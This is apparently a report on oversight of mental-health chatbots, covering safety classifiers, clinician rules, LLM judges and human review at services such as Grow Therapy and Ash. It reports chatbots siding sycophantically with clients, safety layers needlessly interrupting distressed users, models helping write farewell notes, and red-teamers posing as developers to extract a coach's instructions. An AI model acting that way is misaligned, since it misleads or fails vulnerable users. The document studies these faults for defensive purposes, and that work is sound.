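The average PTSD score dropped from 5.89 to 4.66 on a scale from 0 to 16. The drop was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (d=0.28), the usual measure of how widely scores vary, and is conventionally considered small. The researchers didn't adjust for testing several symptoms at once, but the PTSD result (p=0.004) would still be statistically significant after a standard adjustment for the five questionnaires, so the drop was probably not due to chance.

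The study can't show that Socrates 2.0 caused the drop, because it had no control group. People often join a study like this when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Participants could also have been receiving other treatment, which the study allowed.

It is even less clear what the result means for people with PTSD. Participants didn't need a diagnosis. Held and colleagues describe their symptoms as generally mild, yet the average PTSD score was above 4, the cut-off the paper gives for probable PTSD, both before and after the four weeks. Some participants may well have had PTSD, but a four-question screen can't establish who did, and the paper doesn't report results for them separately.

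The study also had no group using Socrates without its supervisor, so it can't show whether the supervisor helped. Some users complained of repetitive questions, and others found the tool too shallow for trauma and complex emotions. Held and colleagues suspect that the supervisor contributed to the repetition by pulling the conversation back to the original belief whenever the user tried to change the subject. This would be a nuisance in most conversations, but it could be dangerous if the new subject were more urgent.

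Socrates 2.0 was meant to accompany treatment by a clinician, but participants tried it on its own. A better test would randomly assign people with diagnosed PTSD who are in therapy to practise with either Socrates 2.0 or ordinary worksheets.

### A safety layer that acts before the reply

A check can prevent more harm if it acts before the chatbot writes its reply. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a separate safety layer that works this way. Nearly all of them work for Sword Health, the digital-health company that sponsored the study.

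Each time the user sends a message, a small classifier uses the message and the earlier conversation to label it as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The developers tuned the classifier to miss as few risks as possible, which causes more false alarms. When it flags a risk, GPT-5-chat checks the conversation against a written policy and dismisses flags caused by figures of speech, academic questions or past events with no sign of present danger.

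If GPT-5-chat confirms the risk, the layer adds instructions before the chatbot replies, telling it to acknowledge what the user has said and offer suitable crisis help while keeping the conversation going. If the danger is unclear, the chatbot should ask about it first. The layer doesn't check the finished reply, so it relies on the chatbot to follow these instructions.

On one public set of prompts, a second check by GPT-5-chat cut false alarms from 10% of safe prompts to 1.6%, while the share of dangerous prompts caught fell slightly, from 88.8% to 87.7%. On Reddit posts about mental health, which are closer to what a support chatbot would receive, false alarms fell only from 7.5% to 5.9%.

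The main study used 200 fictional patients based on such posts. An LLM played the patients in conversations with two chatbots, one running on GPT-5-chat and the other on the open-source Qwen3.5-27B. When the layer first confirmed a risk, the researchers split the conversation into two versions with the same history. They let the layer guide the chatbot's replies in one version and turned the layer off in the other.

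Five licensed psychologists then rated how the chatbot handled the danger, without knowing that they were comparing two conditions. They judged escalation proper if the chatbot asked about the danger, offered suitable crisis resources and responded with the right degree of urgency. The table shows the estimated probability of proper escalation with 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true figures under the statistical model.

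| Chatbot model | Layer off | Layer on | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% (14.0–44.7) | 87.5% (66.0–96.0) | 59.2 (39.3–73.5) |
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% (27.9–85.9) | 88.5% (68.6–96.7) | 25.6 (7.2–50.0) |

Only Qwen rose from 28.3% to 87.5%. GPT-5-chat handled danger better without help and gained less than half as much, perhaps as little as 7 points. Companies that use a stronger or newer model should expect a gain closer to GPT-5-chat's. Most of the improvement came from fixing replies that did too little. The psychologists saw no meaningful increase in overreaction, and the chatbots' rapport with the patient did not get worse.

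These estimates mainly show how well the instructions work once the layer has detected a danger, which was the harder step. The layer eventually flagged 92% of the conversations that at least one psychologist considered dangerous, but in about 35% of them its first flag came later than the first psychologist's. In 21%, the flag came at least two turns late, and the chatbot had no guidance until then. The layer also flagged 15% of the safe conversations.

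Some of this error reflects disagreement among psychologists about what counts as danger. When more than one psychologist flagged a conversation, their first flags were more than one turn apart in a quarter of cases. They agreed only moderately on whether the chatbot had escalated properly, and they disagreed especially about threats to other people. The layer's flags for harm to others were right 84% of the time if one psychologist's concern was enough, but only 55% if most psychologists had to agree.

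The study used simulated patients, who may be clearer and more consistent than real people in a crisis. Areias and colleagues didn't test how false alarms affect safe conversations or how long the extra steps delay replies. A clinic would need to know both before installing the layer.

### Rules written by clinicians

When GPT-5-chat dismisses a flag, a supervisor may struggle to find out why. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to make every decision traceable. Their team at the University of California, Irvine, drafted four rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them.

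| Rule | What it requires | If the reply breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | In a crisis, or in any conversation about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 (the US suicide and crisis line) or 911 | Replace the reply with a message giving crisis resources |
| Referral | If distress or impairment is moderate or worse, or there is a crisis, the reply must suggest a licensed medical or mental-health professional | Keep the reply and add a referral |
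| Medication | The reply must not give a dose of a medicine it names, or instructions for taking it | Replace the reply |
| Non-reinforcement | In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behaviour | Replace the reply |

Under the rules, "I can't take it anymore" counts as a sign of crisis if the user is talking about their life, but not if they are talking about a breakup. A chatbot may always validate an emotion, but it may not mention a calorie figure to someone with disordered eating, even to warn that the figure is too low.

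The system checks each drafted reply against the rules before the user sees it. Llama-3.3-70B, an LLM, reads the user's message and the draft and answers sixteen factual questions, such as whether the user mentions lethal means and whether the draft names a medicine. A text search overrides the model's answer on whether the draft contains 988 or 911. Ordinary code then applies the rules to the answers. For example, if a user says that life isn't worth living and the draft recommends a therapist but gives no crisis number, the code replaces the draft and records the rule and the answers that triggered the change. The clinicians had not yet approved the wording of the replacement messages.

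If the LLM can't answer a question, the code assumes the more dangerous answer. The researchers chose this policy, and the clinicians agreed to keep it after seeing how many harmless replies it blocked.

The team used a program to check all 393,216 valid combinations of answers and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome. This proves that the rules are consistent, but not that the answers are correct. An LLM gives fifteen of the sixteen answers, and it can misread the conversation. It sees only one message and one reply, so it may also miss danger that builds up gradually.

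The two clinicians also independently labelled 94 user messages with the type of crisis, its severity and the relevant rules. The table shows how often they agreed on whether each rule was relevant. A Cohen's kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

| Rule | Agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | 80 of 94 | 0.59 |
| Referral | 76 of 94 | 0.50 |
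| Medication | 93 of 94 | 0.88 |
| Non-reinforcement | 85 of 94 | 0.72 |

The two clinicians agreed least on the two rules that depend on severity, and gave the same severity level to only 59 of the 94 messages. For 52 messages, the team settled a disagreement by using the more experienced clinician's label. The team also used that clinician's written answers to settle four open questions about the rules. The rules are much easier to inspect than an LLM's judgement, but they represent the views of two people, and largely of one where the two disagreed.

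### How the rules compared with an LLM judge

Lyu and colleagues gave the same rules to an LLM judge that ran on the same model. The judge read each conversation and decided which rules the reply had broken, without answering the sixteen questions. The two methods reached the same final outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations.

| Test | Rule system | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| False crisis alarms, where clinicians' labels implied no violation | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
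| Missed crisis-resource violations | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in conversations sampled as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Demands for a crisis number when the reply already had one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Average time per check | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The judge did better on most of the measures users would notice. It raised fewer false alarms, blocked far fewer harmless replies and took less than a third of the time. Thirteen violations are too few to show which method misses more of them.

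The judge also wrongly flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911 as needing a crisis number. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it correctly identified one in 54 of them. The model could apparently detect the number but failed to apply the rule correctly. A developer who uses an LLM judge should give it any facts that ordinary software can establish, such as whether a reply contains a phone number.

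A second test used 500 borderline prompts on sensitive health topics that most models in a safety panel had classified as harmless. The rule system at first blocked 6% of the replies. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions, it blocked 16%. The new rules accounted for only 6 of the 50 additional blocks. The main cause was a narrower definition of acute distress in the questions, which left the LLM unable to answer in 56 conversations. The code treated a missing answer as unsafe, so it blocked the replies in all 56.

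Because the system records its reasons, the team could trace the fault to one question. The system still left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged. It added a referral to 364 others, nearly always because the LLM couldn't grade the user's distress or impairment. Sending every uncertain conversation to a person would also have been impractical, because 431 of the 500 contained at least one unanswered question. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system isn't ready for users.

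Rewording a guardrail can matter as much as changing the model. Supervisors should rerun the same test conversations after every edit, and these should include harmless conversations, because a test made up only of crises would have missed this fault. They would also need to rewrite the list of crisis numbers for other countries, because the system would currently reject a reply that gave a British user the right British helpline.

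### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when real crises are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10,000 conversations, of which 50 involve a real crisis. A check that catches 95% of the crises and raises a false alarm in 3% of the other conversations would produce about 48 correct alarms and 300 false ones.

| | Conversations | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
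| Real crisis | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| No crisis | 9,950 | 298.5 | 9,651.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 346 | 9,654 |

On average, only 47.5 of the 346 alerts would be real, or about 14%, so a reviewer would read about six false alarms for every real crisis. At ten minutes per alert, the review would take about 58 hours, including 50 hours on false alarms. Two or three people in crisis would still go unnoticed.

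A more sensitive check would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Catching 99% of crises instead of 95% adds two real alerts and leaves the share at 14%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 3% to 1% reduces the total to 147 alerts and raises the share to 32%. The 15% false-alarm rate from the Sword Health simulation would produce about 1,540 alerts, of which 3% would be real. That rate may not apply in ordinary use, but it shows that a supplier's claim to catch 92% of crises is not enough to plan staffing without the false-alarm rate.

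Figures from Ash show that better results are possible. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing what the software had decided. They found suicide or self-harm risk in six. An LLM judge that the company uses to audit finished conversations had flagged 11, including all six, so 55% of its flags were right, and its false-alarm rate was under 1%. But with only six real cases, its true detection rate could be much lower than 100%.

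Staff capacity also affected the audit's sensitivity. The company ran the judge four times on each conversation. At first, clinicians reviewed a conversation that the live check had missed if the judge flagged it even once. They confirmed a risk in 45 of 276 such conversations, or 16%. They could not sustain that volume, so the company raised the threshold to three flags out of four. In the next batch of the same size, clinicians confirmed a risk in 35 of 68, or 51%. The compromise was sensible, but anyone judging a service should ask whether it chose its threshold for safety or to fit the number of reviewers.

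### What each kind of error costs

If risk detection misses a case, the chatbot carries on as before, nobody knows that it needs correcting, and a person can die. Szoke and colleagues compare risk detection to smoke detectors, whose false alarms people accept because a missed fire is so much worse. They suggest that a slight bias towards false alarms may be right for mental health too, provided that the organisation has enough staff to respond.

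A second layer can catch some of what the first misses. Across 20,000 Ash conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicide or self-harm risk that the live check had missed. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. A second layer helps most when the two layers fail on different conversations. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. The live check missed the code, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered help.

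A false alarm does less harm than a missed crisis, but false alarms happen far more often. They take up reviewers' time, so a real crisis may have to wait behind dozens of false ones. They can also interrupt therapy. In an example from Szoke and colleagues, a depressed person expresses hopelessness and wants to examine the thought, but a standard filter sends them to a list of resources. Such interruptions are especially likely for people with PTSD, because useful conversations about trauma often involve violence, death and past suicidal thoughts. Some users may learn to avoid the words that trigger the check, which would make a later crisis harder to detect.

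Developers need to find out whether a check misses more crises or raises more false alarms for autistic users than for others. A check that relies on typical expressions of distress might miss someone who describes a crisis in a flat, factual way, or flag a blunt remark as a threat. Developers can test this before launch with messages written by autistic people. Even a tool as narrow as Noora could use such a check on its open reply box.

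The right balance also depends on what an alert triggers. A clarifying question does little harm if the alarm is false, so a weak signal can justify it. Blocking a reply is more disruptive, and sending the police to someone's home can be frightening and dangerous. A service can set a low threshold for asking a question and a much higher one for sending the police, which is better than using a single threshold for everything.

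Alerts to staff help only when someone is there to read them. Rush reports that people turned to Socrates 2.0 in situations such as a panic attack at 2 a.m. If reviewers work only office hours, the chatbot's reply and the crisis number on the screen are the only protection until morning.

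## Reviewing past conversations and using the findings

People who review conversations after they end can't change what the chatbot said, but they can find out whether it keeps making the same mistake. They may also notice faults that nobody expected, such as the chatbot taking the user's side in every quarrel, whereas live checks cover only the dangers their designers thought of. The service has to decide how many conversations people will read, how to choose them, and what to do when a reviewer finds a problem.

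### Reading everything or a selection

Reviewers who read every conversation see the ones that software fails to flag. They also learn what ordinary use looks like, which helps them recognise trouble. Reading everything is practical in a small study, and the team that tested Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, reviewed all of its messages. A therapist with a few clients who use a tool between sessions can do the same, and knows those clients better than an outside reviewer could.

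A large service would need many clinicians to read every conversation. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* that Grow Therapy's clients had 352,649 conversations with its between-session coach in ten months, or about 35,000 a month. Assuming a clinician needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 2,900 hours a month. Assuming also that a full-time clinician can read for 120 hours a month, the company would need about 24 clinicians who did nothing else.

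The five-minute figure is a guess. The nearest measurement comes from Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues' *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), in which experts took 5 to 10 minutes to rate ten alternative replies to one user's message. Reviewing a brief check-in with a coach would probably take less time, and reviewing a long conversation could take more.

Scult and colleagues also argue that trying to read everything may make a service less safe, because people are bad at watching for rare events. They cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for more than 30 minutes. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the field's finding that people become worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Improving a chatbot therefore makes its reviewers' job harder, since a tired clinician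 is more likely to miss a bad reply after hundreds of good ones.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Some of the agent's work contained silent defects, which are mistakes with no outward sign of failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when they had just seen the agent fail visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. They were often highly confident after missing a defect. The numbers are small and the tasks were unrelated to mental health, but the results suggest that alertness can fade very quickly.

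Over time, reviewers may stop reading critically. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval can lead reviewers to respond by reflex, and how overseers who rely on automated output may eventually lose the skill to judge it.

This evidence is a weaker argument against reading every conversation than Scult and colleagues suggest. In vigilance experiments, people typically watch for brief signals whose timing they can't control, whereas a clinician reading transcripts can stop, reread and take a break. None of this research shows how many harmful replies clinicians miss in their third hour of reading. A service could measure that by adding test conversations with known faults to the reviewers' queue and counting how many of the faults they catch. This might also help keep reviewers alert.

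Reviewing only a selection of conversations doesn't remove the attention problem either. Flagging helps because faults are more common in flagged conversations, but someone reading a random sample still has to get through many good conversations to find a bad one. Saving reviewers' time is a stronger reason to select, and so is privacy, because fewer users have a stranger read what they wrote.

### How many random conversations to read

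Most reviews cover conversations that software has flagged and a random sample of the rest. The flagged conversations show reviewers the problems the software can recognise. Reviewers can use the random sample to find problems the software misses and to estimate how common a fault is across the whole service.

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 500 conversations, which would be about 70 a month at Grow Therapy's volume. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no example is (499/500)<sup>*n*</sup>, so a service has to read about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

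This assumes that reviewers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they notice only half of the examples they read, the sample has to double to about 3,000 conversations. One example may also not be enough to recognise a pattern. For a 95% chance of finding at least three, even reviewers who notice every example would have to read about 3,150 conversations.

By the same arithmetic, if reviewers read *n* random conversations and find no fault, the true fault rate is probably below 3 in *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table again assumes five minutes per conversation and reviewers who miss nothing.

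| Random conversations read without finding a fault | True rate is probably below (95% confidence) | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 |
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 125 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 |

Reading a random sample of conversations works well for finding common faults in quality, but it is likely to miss rare, serious harms. To find a harm that affects 1 conversation in 10,000, a service has to rely on flags, therapists' reports and users' complaints, because it would otherwise have to read nearly every conversation.

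### Loosening review as evidence builds up

Staff at a new service can read every conversation at first and move to a sample once they have enough evidence. The table suggests they should make this change slowly, because even if they find no faults in 300 conversations, that result is compatible with a fault in nearly 1 of every 100.

Slingshot AI loosened its review of Ash because its clinicians couldn't keep up. It raised the threshold for their review from one flag to three.

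The company could use the first batch to check whether this was safe. Stamatis and colleagues report that the batch included 318 conversations with only one or two flags, all of which had gone through the original process. The company found none in which a user at risk of suicide or self-harm had gone without crisis resources. By the rule of three, the failure rate in that group is probably below 0.94%. The audit's three known failures all came from the group that clinicians continued to review.

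That is decent evidence for the looser threshold, but only for the version of Ash in use at the time. A new model, new instructions or a new group of users could bring new faults, so a service should tighten its review again after any large change.

### Grow Therapy's three layers

Scult and colleagues' account, published in September 2026, describes in unusual detail how a large service combines software with human review. It is also Grow Therapy's own account. Three of its five authors work for the company, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

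Over half of the more than 25,000 clinicians in Grow Therapy's network have at least one client who uses the coach. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, reports that nearly 80,000 clients used the coach in its first five months.

The first layer is preventive design. Licensed clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, drawing on CBT and related therapies. The coach helps clients reflect and practise skills, and refers them to their therapist for questions about diagnosis, medication or changes to treatment. Before a new version reaches clients, an LLM judge scores it in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose of their medication. Other tests check that the coach doesn't treat harmless conversations as emergencies.

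Versions that pass go to some real clients, and the company compares the results with those of the current version. Its own staff and an outside security firm also try to trick the coach into breaking its rules, for instance by posing as a developer who needs to see its instructions.

Live monitoring is the second layer. While one LLM writes the coach's reply, another checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about it. For example, it might ask a client who describes conflict with a partner whether they feel safe at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line and notifies the client's therapist.

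Therapists can read their clients' conversations with the coach, receive safety alerts, and switch the coach off for one client or for all clients. After a safety pause, the therapist decides whether to restore the client's access. Scult and colleagues give no figures for how soon therapists open the alerts or how often they read the conversations, so it's hard to tell how much they use these options.

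In the third layer, another LLM scores every finished conversation for empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of the conversations, giving priority to those in which the safety system intervened. They sample more heavily from low-scoring and unusually long ones, and also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline.

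Reading long conversations is a good idea, because a chatbot may drift from its role over many turns and the heaviest users may be those most at risk. Neither paper gives the number of conversations clinicians read. Ramotar and colleagues say only that they review "a portion of all interactions".

The automated scoring also showed that clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and that clients expressed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. These results are weak evidence that the coach helps, because a client's language can improve without any lasting change in how they feel, and a chatbot that agreed with everyone might do well on both measures.

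### What the flags leave unread

Grow Therapy's clinicians rated flagged conversations as poor about four times as often as unflagged ones, so the flags are clearly useful. Scult and colleagues also say that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but whether that is true depends on how many conversations the software flags, which they don't report.

Suppose the software flags 10% of 35,000 monthly conversations, and 8% of flagged conversations and 2% of unflagged ones are poor. All three percentages are assumptions, chosen to match the fourfold difference.

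| | Conversations | Poor conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,500 | 280 |
| Unflagged | 31,500 | 630 |
| Total | 35,000 | 910 |

A clinician who read every flagged conversation but no others would miss 630 of the 910 poor ones, or 69%. Unflagged conversations have a much lower rate of problems, but there are nine times as many of them.

This result would be the same for any two rates in the same four-to-one ratio as 8% and 2%, but it depends heavily on the share of conversations the software flags. If the software flagged 5% of conversations, it would miss 83% of the poor ones, compared with half if it flagged 20%.

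Flagging still makes good use of a reviewer's time. At five minutes per conversation, a clinician in this example would find a poor conversation about once an hour in the flagged group and once every four hours in the unflagged one. But counting only the problems found in flagged conversations would understate the total. A service can estimate the rest from a random sample, which Grow Therapy collects, but it doesn't publish the result.

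The score used to select conversations for clinicians to review also matters. Scult and colleagues present a mock conversation in which a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coach agrees that the friend is at fault and suggests keeping a distance, without exploring any other view. The automated evaluator rated the conversation unacceptable for sycophancy, effectiveness and staying within the coach's role, but rated its empathy good and its overall quality acceptable. A service that sent clinicians only conversations with low overall scores could miss this one.

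When the evaluator gave a conversation a low score, clinicians were less likely to find a problem if the live safety system had also stepped in. Scult and colleagues think the safety system had often already moved the conversation in a better direction. The evaluator may also be lowering scores because of the interruption, in which case the company could save its clinicians time by correcting the scores.

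Grow Therapy doesn't report how many hours its reviewers work, how often its evaluator agrees with them, or how often its live safety system misses cases or raises false alarms. Its process is sensible, but without these figures a therapist can't tell how well it works.

### Two repairs

Reviewing conversations improves a service only if the findings lead to changes in the chatbot, its guardrails or its tests. At Grow Therapy, clinicians and engineers meet regularly to discuss reviewers' findings, and they deal with some problems between meetings. Scult and colleagues describe how two faults were handled in this process.

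In one case, reviewers noticed that the safety system was interrupting clients who described symptoms of panic and sending them to crisis resources they didn't need. For someone with PTSD who has frequent panic attacks, this could make the coach useless when they most want it. The reviewers decided that the system was too sensitive to this kind of distress, and the company adjusted its thresholds. A later evaluation found that the system made fewer unnecessary interruptions without getting worse at detecting real danger.

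Scult and colleagues don't give the numbers before and after the change. The claim about real danger is harder to support because real crises are rare. Even if the company tested the new thresholds on 100 real crises and the system caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Reviewers can also spot false alarms easily, since each one interrupts a conversation and leaves a record, while a missed crisis may look like any other conversation. Adjusting a safety system based on these reviews can therefore make it miss more crises, unless someone deliberately looks for the missed ones.

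The other fault was sycophancy. When clients talked about conflicts with other people, the coach tended to reinforce their account and didn't help them consider their own part. The team traced this to the amount of past conversation the model received with each new message. As the client's view of the dispute built up over many turns, the coach increasingly mirrored it. The company gave the model less of the earlier conversation, and the coach's scores for avoiding sycophancy then improved.

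Reviewers noticed a pattern in the replies but couldn't see the technical setting that caused it. An instruction to "challenge the client more" might have reduced the pattern without fixing its cause, and made the coach argumentative in short conversations.

Giving the coach less of the conversation could also make it miss something important, such as a client's earlier mention of self-harm or an autistic client's request for literal language. Scult and colleagues don't report testing for this. Their evidence that the repair worked is an improved score on the "non-sycophantic" scale, again reported without figures. If an LLM gave that score, clinicians should also compare conversations from before and after the change without knowing which are which.

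As both repairs suggest, each change should be tested for the fault it was meant to fix and for the opposite fault. A chatbot that interrupts less could miss more crises, and one with less memory could be less sycophantic but more forgetful. The conversations that revealed the original fault can then be added to the standard tests, with identifying details removed, to check that later versions don't reintroduce it.

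Scult and colleagues advise therapists to look for growing agreement between automated and human evaluation as a sign that the review loop is working. This advice is reasonable only if the clinicians score conversations before seeing the automated evaluation. Otherwise, agreement may grow because the clinicians have started to defer to the software.

### How well LLM judges match clinicians

If an LLM chooses which conversations clinicians read, clinicians won't see the ones it wrongly passes over. Researchers usually test an LLM judge by checking whether it agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. The scores in the table can be read like Cohen's kappa, but the studies use different statistics, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

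| Study | What people or judges rated | Agreement among human raters | Agreement between judges and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated conversations testing responses to suicide risk | 0.77 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Reese and colleagues | 64 replies to users showing signs of psychosis | 0.80 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Badawi and colleagues | Replies to 1,000 single messages about mental health | – | 0.85–0.95 for guidance, 0.26–0.69 for safety |
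| Jafari and colleagues | 360 replies about high-risk mental-health problems | 0.09–0.30 | – |

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) report the best result in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They work for Spring Health, a mental-health company that developed VERA-MH, an open-source safety test for chatbots. Six clinicians and four LLM judges rated conversations using the test's detailed scoring form, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The LLM judges matched the clinicians' majority verdict about as well as individual clinicians matched each other. When a judge rated the same conversations five times, its verdicts hardly changed.

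The judges' agreement with the clinicians was lower than the overall figure, at 77% to 85%, when most of the clinicians thought that a chatbot's behaviour had a high potential for harm. These are the cases that matter most, and a reviewer who relied on the judge would miss roughly one in five of them. Agreement also seemed lower when the simulated user was less open about their suicidal thoughts, though the groups were too small to be sure.

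VERA-MH also shows that developers can fix a flawed judge. In the first round of checks, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the judge was far too lenient, rating 88% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for clinicians. Clinicians gave the worst rating, "actively damaging", 7% of the time, and the judge never gave it. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), narrower questions and a step-by-step structure helped raise agreement to at least 0.77.

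Other LLM judges are lenient too, particularly about warmth. Badawi and colleagues compared four LLM judges with three experts with psychiatric training. All four judges scored empathy higher than the experts did, by up to 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) found that a judge gave credit for stock phrases that acknowledged nothing about the user's feelings. The judge also gave good risk-assessment scores to replies that never mentioned suicide, self-harm or violence.

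In PTSD tools, the mistake a reviewer most needs to find is warm sympathy that leaves a patient's self-blame unchanged. A judge that rewards warmth may score such a reply highly, and might also mark down a plain, literal reply that an autistic user would prefer. Developers should ask a judge specific questions, such as whether the reply examined a patient's belief that an assault was their fault, and have clinicians or autistic users check the judge's answers.

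The low safety figures in the study by Badawi and colleagues measure how similarly the judges and experts ranked nine chatbot models. The experts gave nearly all the models high marks for safety, averaging about 4.7 out of 5, and small disagreements can change a ranking when scores are that close. The figures show that the judges were poor at telling fairly safe models apart, but they are weaker evidence of whether the judges would notice a dangerous reply.

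Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. A good reply should neither endorse the delusion nor argue with it. The best single judge scored 0.75 against the human verdicts, and a majority vote of three judges scored 0.74. The test was small, and the two people who set the standard were not domain experts.

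*aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that averaging judges' scores can do harm when one judge differs sharply from the others on safety, because the average hides the disagreement. A service that uses several judges would do better to send such conversations to a person.

A judge's strictness can also change unintentionally. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, found that small changes in a judge's instructions can alter how strictly it scores. A judge can also be consistently wrong, as when the Irvine team's judge called for a crisis number in replies that already had one. After any change to the judge, a service should rerun it on a fixed set of conversations that clinicians have already scored. Otherwise, an apparent improvement in the chatbot may only reflect a more lenient judge.

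### When the clinicians disagree

All of this assumes that the clinicians are right. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies, using shared instructions and five-point scales. The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on every factor, and worst for replies about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points.

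Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists' scores differed because of their priorities rather than carelessness. Some prioritized safety, while others focused on keeping the person engaged or gave more weight to the person's culture. A reply that immediately recommends a crisis line may look responsible to a psychiatrist who puts safety first but dismissive to one focused on engagement, so averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

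Spring Health's clinicians agreed much better, probably in large part because their form broke each judgement into clear, specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They also trained together, received feedback during the study and worked for the same employer, so shared habits may have helped too. Even so, they disagreed on about a quarter of ratings. The most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale.

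A service therefore has to decide what counts as a good reply before it asks reviewers or software to look for bad ones. It should have two clinicians independently read some of the same conversations, and record where they disagree. If they regularly disagree about one kind of reply, the service should decide how to judge it and add that to the review instructions, because software trained on the clinicians' average ratings would hide the disagreement.

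### Who may read the conversations

Every kind of review reduces clients' privacy. Grow Therapy allows only the client's therapist and designated quality reviewers to read individual conversations. Unlike the therapist, the reviewers are usually strangers to the client. Because they concentrate on safety alerts and long or troubled conversations, they are likely to read some of the most private things that clients write.

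There is little research on how users feel about having their past conversations reviewed. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental-health conditions and used general-purpose chatbots for support. Four had PTSD and one was autistic. Some liked the idea of sharing conversations with a therapist. One suggested that a care provider could recommend the chatbot and review what the participant wrote, and another thought that sharing would let her therapist learn sooner how she was feeling.

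Others confided in a chatbot because no person was there. One man knew ChatGPT wouldn't judge him, so he felt able to tell it things he had deliberately kept from his therapist. The autistic participant found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot than with a counsellor or doctor. Several participants valued a chatbot's memory but wanted to choose what it kept.

These interviews can't show how many users hold each view, and the people who welcomed review were talking about their own therapists. They might feel differently about a company's staff. Still, the interviews suggest that if users know someone may read their messages, some will leave out the thoughts a reviewer most needs to see. Hiding the review would make conversations more candid, but it would deceive people who are often vulnerable.

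Before the first conversation, a service should tell users who can read their chats, in words as plain as "your therapist can see this chat". It can remove names and other identifying details before quality reviewers read a conversation, although a detailed account of a trauma may still identify someone. It can also record each time someone opens a conversation and show the user that record. Therapists should also discuss access with clients, because a client who doesn't want the therapist to read everything may still agree to safety alerts.

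## Acting when a user has been given harmful advice

A reviewer who finds harmful advice in an old conversation can stop the chatbot from repeating it, but the user has already read it and may be following it. Someone has to find that user, correct the advice and learn whether it did any damage. Services have little evidence for planning this work, because researchers have mostly measured harmful advice in tests with invented users.

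### What the tests found

In 2025, researchers in Poland tested how 29 chatbots responded to someone becoming suicidal. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes messages that progressed from "I feel very depressed" to saying that the user was about to take a bottle of pills. No chatbot responded adequately. Scienceline reports that 15 gave marginal responses, which fell short without seeming to increase the danger, and 14 did worse. Twenty-four of the chatbots were intended for mental-health care, and the other five were general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Most gave US emergency numbers. Even after the researchers supplied a location, only just over half gave the right number.

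Axios' *Study* (2026) covers an August 2026 evaluation by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. Sometimes they did this while advising the user to seek support, so a reviewer who only checks for a crisis number would approve the reply.

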